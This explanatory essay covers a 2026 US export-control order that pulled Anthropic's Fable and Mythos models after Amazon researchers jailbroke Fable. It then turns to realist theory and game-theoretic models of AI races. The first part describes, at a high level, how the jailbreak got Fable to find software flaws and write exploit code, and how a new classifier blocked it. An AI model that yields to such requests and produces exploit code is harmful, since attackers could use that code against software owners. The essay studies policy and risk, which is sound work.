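The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might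 reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered every foreigner, not just those from the countries named in the regulation.

It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities:

| What the government controls | Who or what it affects | Main difficulty |
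|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Replies that could help someone attack a computer system, for example | Someone must identify them among all the others |
| Any access to the model | Every foreign user | Using a model remotely may not be an export at all |

Controlling a model's answers would come closest to controlling a particular use of it. Just Security points out that a foreign user could try to get code for a missile guidance system through an ordinary web page, without access to the model's weights. But the letter named the models themselves and set no test for individual answers.

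Controlling access went further than past practice. The Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology, and Mayer Brown says companies widely relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not authorize such controls.

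The best argument for the government relies on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities that way, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is fair, but it weakens if distillation is routine, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do it.

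### The dispute over the cyber risk

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix any flaws in it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, foreigners could still get every capability in Amazon's report elsewhere, despite the order.

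Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Setting aside the flaws that Amazon found, one could fairly argue for acting quickly because Fable had the full hacking ability of Mythos behind its safeguards, and a friendly tester had got past some of those safeguards within days of the release. Anthropic concedes that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, but says testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

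Anthropic also objected to the standard and the procedure. It said that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every company. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a law that is transparent and based on technical facts. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

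### What ended the shutdown

The government first relaxed the controls on Mythos, the product with fewer safeguards, while Fable remained unavailable to everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) describes the approved users as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

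This order of events makes sense if the government was controlling who could use the model because it could not control how they used it. Officials can investigate a power company and trust it to look for flaws in its own systems, but they cannot do the same for hundreds of millions of customers. OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 first to vetted partners at the government's request, according to DW.

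Fable came back because Anthropic changed its filters. The company trained a new classifier to screen requests and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks.

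The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, which is hard to avoid when the purpose of a request is unclear. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day about software flaws, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the attackers' requests and 5 per cent of all others will block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98 per cent of the requests it blocks will be legitimate. A less strict filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more attackers through.

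The company can at least choose where to set that balance, but the government's order stopped bookkeeping as well as hacking. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls such orders blunt tools and says the United States lacks proportionate remedies for security problems in AI models. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the shutdown hurt the cyberdefenders the models were helping and angered Europeans.

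Even this blunt control was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it could switch off. Commerce could not have recalled an open-weight model this way. Foreign competitors saw an opportunity. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

The government has kept the option of doing it again. In an executive order of 2 June, it had asked developers to share their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

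## Why anarchy is said to force states to compete

A government may want AI for its hospitals, factories or army regardless of what other governments do. The stronger claim, based on anarchy, is that a great power has to compete over such a technology even if it would happily leave its rivals alone, because nobody can guarantee that they will leave it alone.

### From anarchy to competition

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that states under anarchy end up competing because those that want to survive have to rely on their own strength. States that do this badly lose territory, influence or independence, and the rest copy the methods of the most successful. Waltz compared this to a market, in which firms that ignore cheaper competitors go out of business.

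John Mearsheimer reached a harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), from five premises:

- No authority stands above states.
- Every great power can do the others some military harm.
- No state can be certain that another will not use its power against it, now or later.
- Survival is each state's most important goal.
- States think strategically about how to survive.

A state that accepts all five premises has reason to fear other states, even though none of the premises is that states are aggressive. It also cannot know how much power will be enough in twenty years. Mearsheimer concluded that it should take whatever extra power it can get without giving up too much. The safest position is hegemony, which means being so dominant that no other state can seriously threaten it.

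Scholars call Mearsheimer's theory offensive realism and Waltz's defensive realism. Waltz thought that states want enough power to be secure, and that a state that seeks much more frightens others into allying against it. His theory implies that the United States and China should each try not to fall far behind in AI, while Mearsheimer's implies that each should seek a lead the other can never close. But Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world without clear nuclear superiority, which he considered unlikely.

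Some writers on AI think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could provide that kind of superiority. Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI and global hegemony in a 2019 book chapter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites him for the idea that a state with a decisive lead could replace anarchy with hierarchy. If so, the winner would escape the insecurity that anarchy creates, and every other state would depend on its goodwill. That would be the strongest reason to race, but it depends on a forecast about technology that offensive realism cannot provide.

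In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start closer to Waltz. They say that states without a central authority put their own strength first because they need to protect themselves, not out of "a desire for dominance", and so try to preserve their relative power. They state these premises briefly, as settled background, and add that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the situation. Yet their recommended strategy relies on states deterring one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. They evidently think that states under anarchy can restrain each other as well as race.

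### Jervis and the security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) explains why states may compete even when they all want the same thing. He starts with Rousseau's story of a group of hunters who will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will chase a rabbit himself. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to cheat while the other cooperates, so in a single round even complete trust is not enough to secure cooperation.

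Jervis thought that the harm from being exploited did most to drive the dilemma. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a hunter with one partner values a shared stag at 4, a rabbit caught while his partner waits for the stag at 3, a rabbit when both chase rabbits at 2, and waiting alone at 1. He should wait for the stag if he thinks his partner is at least 50 per cent likely to wait too. If waiting alone would make him starve, and he values that at −7, he needs to be at least 90 per cent sure, even though he values the stag as much as before.

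States under the same anarchy also differ in this way. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours and feared revolution, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries' affairs.

How much harm a state suffers from being exploited over AI depends on how fast the technology changes the balance of power. If AI takes decades to transform economies and armies, as electricity did, a state that trusts a rival and is deceived will suffer but will probably have some time to respond. If a rival could reach superintelligence within months, the state might never recover from a single deception. American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme to build it thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet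 lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

Officials can also choose to compete because they overlook the possibility that both sides could hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. The railway was also a general-purpose technology, and a memorandum on AI that compared only winning with losing would omit the same possibility.

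States also face the security dilemma, which the hunters do not. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, argued that this navy could never bring Britain nearer to Berlin, whereas a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain. But the Germans knew the British navy could seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

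Jervis argued that the dilemma varies with two conditions. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | The most dangerous world: a peaceful state arms like an aggressor, and striking first may pay | There is a security dilemma, but states can protect themselves without threatening others as much |
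| **States can tell them apart** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression may pay; peaceful states get some warning | The safest world: peaceful states can buy defensive arms and show that they mean no harm |

### Where AI falls among the four worlds

AI almost certainly belongs in the upper row, because rivals can rarely see what it is for. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly agree on this point, though on little else. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the essays, which concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of tasks. Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

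Two other contributors to the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would help rivals tell military AI from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. This would not be enough to move AI to the lower row, because a plainly military system could still be used for either attack or defence.

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders is much less clear, and the answer may differ from one kind of conflict to another. James Fearon, also writing in the collection, guesses that AI will help defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and AI improves surveillance and targeting. He also thinks nuclear deterrence will survive. A state trying to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike would need thousands of things to go right in an operation it could never test, and the rival could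 add decoys, hide weapons or smuggle them in. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident, and suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defence work.

Fearon expects AI to help cyberattackers, but if both sides have it, both can also find and repair their own flaws, and he does not know which effect will be larger. If only one side had such a capability, it could gain a large advantage for a while. Commanders who suspect that a rival has broken into their systems may also hesitate to start a complicated operation. In biology, Fearon worries more about terrorists and laboratory accidents than about states, which have to consider retaliation and their own populations' health.

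AI therefore probably creates a real security dilemma. Defence probably has the advantage on land and between nuclear arsenals, while attack may have it in cyberspace. Nobody can be very sure of this, because the most important weapons do not exist yet. Leaders' beliefs about this balance may matter more than the balance itself. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. That risk would be real even if Fearon is right that the rival's attempt would fail.

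Kreps argues that if the danger comes mainly from states guessing at one another's progress, a long, opaque approach to AGI is worse than a quick, visible one. Once developed, advanced AI might help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Her argument depends on rivals being able to see benchmark results and the scale of training, and she admits that a state may suffer if it is open about its progress while its rival stays secretive. A race also gives each side more reason for secrecy, so her solution needs some of the trust that the security dilemma destroys.

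### Relative gains

States may refuse a bargain that would make both of them better off because they care who gains more. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that a partner's larger gain today can become a threat tomorrow. He expressed this as:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), U is how much a state values an agreement, V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much it minds the gap. Suppose the United States gains 3 from an agreement on chips and China gains 5. The United States then values the agreement at 3 − 2k, so it refuses if k is above 1.5. Grieco expected k to be low between allies and high between states that might fight each other.

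Duncan Snidal (1991) replied that this matters much less when there are more than two states. If a third state of equal importance takes no part in the agreement, the United States falls 2 behind China but moves 3 ahead of the third state. If it cares about both gaps equally, its average position improves by 0.5, so its concern with relative gains becomes a reason to sign. States that refuse good bargains because they fear one rival may be overtaken by all the other states.

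Snidal's reply is weakest for AI, since only two great powers are serious contenders and each watches the other more closely than it watches India or Brazil. But even with so few rivals, relative gains threaten a state's survival only if its rival can turn them into force. Fearon uses North Korea to show how difficult nuclear weapons make this. Its economy is tiny compared with America's, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. On this argument, even very fast growth driven by AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. It could still help in a conflict over something less vital, and a larger economy brings influence in many other ways.

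In *AI Governance*, Dafoe gives a reason to expect relative gains to matter more in AI than they did with nuclear weapons. A state that can already retaliate with thermonuclear weapons gains little from its 300th warhead. Each further advance in AI may still bring a large benefit, so there may be no point at which a state can stop and feel safe. How much this raises k depends on whether the benefit is military or mostly commercial.

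### The commitment problem

War kills people and wastes money, so two states should both do better by agreeing in advance to the outcome they would expect from fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning, which should settle for roughly 80 per cent of what is at stake. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to make such bargains. He did not think anarchy was a sufficient answer, and thought secrets and bluffing explained the failure better. Another explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to honour a bargain once it has grown stronger.

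Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

- **War now** is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state.
- **Peace** can give it the whole prize in the first period. In the second, the stronger rival will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The total is 1.2.

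Peace is better, so the states can reach a bargain. Now suppose that one state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 in the first period to 0.2 in the second. For this declining state, war is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, and peace is worth at most 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1, so it fights. Both states would prefer a peaceful split of, say, 1.55 for the declining state and 0.45 for the rising state, which would get only 0.3 from war. But to deliver that split, the rising state would have to hand over 0.55 in the second period, when it could get more by breaking its promise, and no court can enforce that promise.

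This is the most precise version of the argument that anarchy causes conflict, because it identifies what a higher authority would do. It also shows that anarchy alone is not enough to cause war, since both examples are equally anarchic and only one ends in war. Powell (2006) worried that "commitment problem" was becoming a label for any failure to agree. He showed that one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains preventive war, attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. At Munich in 1938, for example, the fate of Czechoslovakia also affected how strong Germany would be in the next crisis. Advanced chips may have a similar effect today, because a government that makes concessions on them may have less bargaining power later.

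The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In a ten-period version of the example, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If it falls in one step after the first period, war at the start is worth 4.9 to that state and peace at most 3.6. If it falls evenly over the ten periods, peace can be worth up to 5.2, so a bargain is possible. A general-purpose technology that spreads over decades is like the gradual case, while an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would be like the sudden one.

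Forecasts of when AGI will arrive therefore affect how likely a preventive war seems, and they vary widely. Kreps, in a work with colleagues, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Karl Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies will then need more than a few years to absorb it. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

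### Would a state go to war over AI?

Preventive war means fighting now to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. Mueller considers a preventive attack the route to conflict most closely tied to an AI race. An attacker might aim missiles at data centres, sabotage a power supply, corrupt a model or assassinate researchers. Some of these methods are cheap and hard to trace, so they might tempt even a government that would never risk open war.

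The record of nuclear weapons suggests that such temptations are real but governments often resist them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. American officials could see the shift in power coming, and China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States did not attack. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

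Both leading AI powers now have nuclear weapons, which make preventive war less attractive. In the two-period example, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.7 instead of 0.1, it is worth only 0.9 to the declining state, while peace is worth 1 even if the rival takes everything in the second period. The declining state therefore prefers peace, even though the shift in power is as large as before. This is why Fearon, whose work did much to explain preventive war, doubts that AGI justifies one. If AI could disarm a nuclear state, however, the attacker would lose less by fighting, and preventive war would become tempting again.

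Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not stop a rival's programme. They still think leaders might risk an attack if they saw an intelligence explosion under way in the other country, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Taiwan is a more likely place for a crisis to begin, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already in dispute. Mueller points out that China may prefer to let the Americans go first and copy them, in which case a Chinese attack would destroy what China hoped to steal.

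### The case against compulsion

Charles Glaser accepts most of the realist premises but denies that self-help must lead to competition. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), he argued that a state relying on its own judgement must weigh the risk of being cheated if it cooperates against the risk, if it competes, of losing the arms race or frightening a rival that meant no harm. Sometimes competing is the greater risk, so cooperation is in the state's own interest. Restraint can also give a rival evidence of peaceful intentions, because giving up offensive weapons would hinder a state planning aggression. Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, similarly thought that the main disagreement between realists and neoliberals was over how much conflict is unnecessary for states that want security.

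Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did this for its own safety, since a Soviet accident could have killed Americans. AI safety research offers similar opportunities to cooperate, but the signals Glaser had in mind are harder to send with AI, because rivals can see a state scrap a bomber but cannot easily tell whether it has given up an offensive use of a model.

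The three risks in Rendall and colleagues' title strengthen Glaser's argument. A state that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or build a superintelligence that nobody can control. Loss of control is especially important for the argument from anarchy, because it gives a state that wants to survive a reason not to race. If even the winner is likely to lose control, winning alone is worse than both sides holding back. The states would then no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma but in the position of Jervis's hunters, who only need to trust each other.

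Leaders would have to believe this, and some might gamble anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger is a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. Aschenbrenner's argument would be stronger if a government had committed in advance to slowing down.

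Wendt's criticism of Waltz implies that he rejects an earlier step in the argument, the inference from anarchy to self-help. His best-known example is that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. British missiles could destroy American cities, so capability alone cannot explain the difference. The example also challenges Mearsheimer's premise that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, because even if complete certainty is impossible, the United States is sure enough of Britain's intentions to leave British missiles out of its war plans.

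Wendt's theory is harder to apply to AI and China. Shared ideas can sustain a rivalry as easily as a friendship, and the theory offers no quick way to replace one with the other. Friendship also has limits, as when the American order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026 applied to British users as well as Chinese ones. Wendt can show that anarchy did not make the United States and China rivals, but a government already facing a suspicious rival still has to decide how much to spend on AI this year.

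Other critics argue that competitive policies come mainly from forces inside states, not from the international system. In the late 1950s, American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States built almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may sincerely fear China but also benefit when fear of China weakens regulation. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

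Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. This evidence needs care, because a state that was racing might well hide it, and a shortage of advanced chips would slow China down whatever its leaders wanted. The American record is more informative, since the United States has the means to compete and claims to be doing so. Yet it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on the race would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment, unless it thought the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

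In explanations based on leaders' beliefs, the same balance of power can produce different amounts of fear. Dafoe points out that leaders may be overconfident, may value winning for its own sake, or may think that national honour is at stake. Prestige was probably a major motive in the race to the Moon. Each side may also convince itself that its own AI is safer than its rival's, and so take more risks because it overestimates the rival's recklessness.

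A realist can answer that lobbyists and anxious leaders succeed because the danger is plausible, which it is because no authority stands above states. That is a fair reply, but it reduces anarchy's role to making the fear possible, while companies, officials and leaders decide how large it grows. Rendall and colleagues warn that if American talk of a race convinces Beijing, China may feel it has to join one.

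## What models of a technology race predict

The argument from anarchy does not establish how bad a disaster would have to be before a state did better by holding back. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built simple mathematical models to work this out. The models help identify which assumptions decide the outcome, and when a change that sounds helpful, such as making the technology safer, would make a race more dangerous. They do not provide estimates of how likely a disaster is, because most of the numbers in them are invented.

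### One rivalry, several games

Suppose two equally capable states are trying to be first with a new technology. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. Each state can be careful or rush, and rushing risks a disaster that costs each of them D and leaves nobody with the prize. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning. If one rushes, the chance of disaster is 0.2, and when there is no disaster the state that rushed wins nine times out of ten. If both rush, the chance of disaster is 0.3, and otherwise each wins half the time. A state can therefore expect:

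| | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2D = 0.08 − 0.2D |
| **It rushes** | 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2D = 0.72 − 0.2D | 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3D = 0.35 − 0.3D |

Against a careful rival, rushing pays if 0.72 − 0.2D is more than 0.5, which is true when D is below 1.1. Against a rival that rushes, it pays if 0.35 − 0.3D is more than 0.08 − 0.2D, which is true when D is below 2.7. The cost of a disaster therefore decides which game the states are in:

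- **D below 1.1.** Rushing pays whatever the rival does, so both rush, even though both would do better if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 1, each state gets 0.05 instead of 0.5.
- **D between 1.1 and 2.7.** Each state does best by doing what the other does, so care sustains itself once both expect it, and so does rushing. This is an assurance game, which Jervis illustrated with the stag hunt.
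- **D above 2.7.** Care pays whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma.

The lack of a world government matters most when D is below 1.1, because each state then gains by breaking a promise to be careful, and a promise is worth little unless somebody can enforce it. In the assurance game, neither state wants to break a promise that it expects the other to keep, so they need reassurance more than enforcement. If D is 1.2, a state should be careful only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that its rival will be, but if D is 2, 28 per cent is enough.

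In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the usual case for racing, which they describe as a prisoner's dilemma. One of their reasons is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This is a good reason in an assurance game, where a rival might otherwise have been careful. In a prisoner's dilemma the rival would rush anyway, so their case also depends on showing that racing is more dangerous, or less rewarding, than its supporters think.

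The states could also be in a fourth game, which game theorists call chicken. If two rushing states are much more dangerous than one, with a 0.5 chance of disaster when both rush, then for D between about 0.57 and 1.1 each state wants to rush only if the other doesn't. Each state can then gain by convincing its rival that it will never slow down.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find much the same pattern in a model where rivals can change speed at any time. Two firms improve their technology while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither firm can improve on by changing its own behaviour. When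 the risk is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the firms advance no faster than the threshold. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The boundaries depend on α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g, the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. Only racing survives if the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing survives if it is above (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. But a firm far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing even where pacing could have lasted, because safety would take too long to catch up. The model is about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

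### What each side knows about the other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, suggests that rivals would be less safe if they knew more about each other. This is surprising because ignorance can feed the security dilemma. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, set by luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

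A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much ability matters relative to cutting corners.

With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 4, the formulas give a higher risk of disaster the more the teams know about capability. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is about 8 per cent. If each knows both, it is about 23 per cent. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. A team that also knows its rival's capability cuts corners whenever the rival is close behind, even if both are very capable.

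Disaster can be more likely when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance is about 78 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. It is lowest, at 50 per cent, when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but it is hard to imagine two great powers knowing nothing about how good their own laboratories are.

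In that model the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made luck part of the outcome. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, the first state wins with probability:

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. In the main numerical example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The model also allows the loser's carelessness to cause a disaster. This raises the risk further, because each state then benefits less from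 its own caution.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the American and British governments thought that effort would reliably bring results. They then spent heavily on the bomb, and the United States later tested it even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

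Their other cases differ in what states knew about the gap between them. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they had a close rival, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Argentina and Brazil, which were plainly far behind the nuclear powers, did not race to catch up. These examples fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because each combination of gap and knowledge has only one case and countries have many other reasons not to build nuclear weapons.

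Neither model lets a state respond to what its rival does, and allowing responses changes the value of information. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm can see its rival's latest work, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Information about whether a rival is keeping its word therefore helps both sides hold back, even though information about its capability can make a close race more dangerous. Inspectors who could confirm that a data centre was idle without seeing the models inside would show compliance without revealing capability. Public test scores, by contrast, show that the best Chinese model is some months behind the best American one, but little about how carefully either country's laboratories work.

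### More rivals

Extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity between teams (e) and the importance of capability (μ) are both 1 and teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the same increase lowers the risk from 3 per cent to just over 1 per cent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to skimp on safety.

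*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines rivalry between laboratories as AI automates more and more of its own development. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory ruins them all. With three laboratories, each takes into account only about a third of the danger its own speed creates.

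In Gan's main case, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes at the start that laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would help if laboratories were already racing that hard, but not whether they are.

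The American laboratories have a government that could impose a common rule on them, so much of this rivalry does not result from anarchy. So far the government has asked for less than that. On 29 September 2026, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. Washington might refuse to set a speed limit because it fears China. Anarchy would then contribute to the rivalry between the laboratories, but only through the government's choice.

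Gan also finds that open publication could slow the race. This does not contradict the earlier results on public information, which concern knowing how close a rival is rather than sharing discoveries with it. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own work, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication takes time, and companies keep some research secret. Washington would object mainly because findings published by American laboratories would also reach China.

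### When safer technology raises the risk

If D is 3 in the two-state example, each state does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so neither rushes and there is no disaster. Suppose engineers then halve the chance of disaster from rushing, to 0.1 if one state rushes and 0.15 if both do. Rushing against a careful rival is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.51, just above the 0.5 from being careful. Rushing is also the better choice against a rival that rushes. Both states therefore rush, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent because the technology has become safer.

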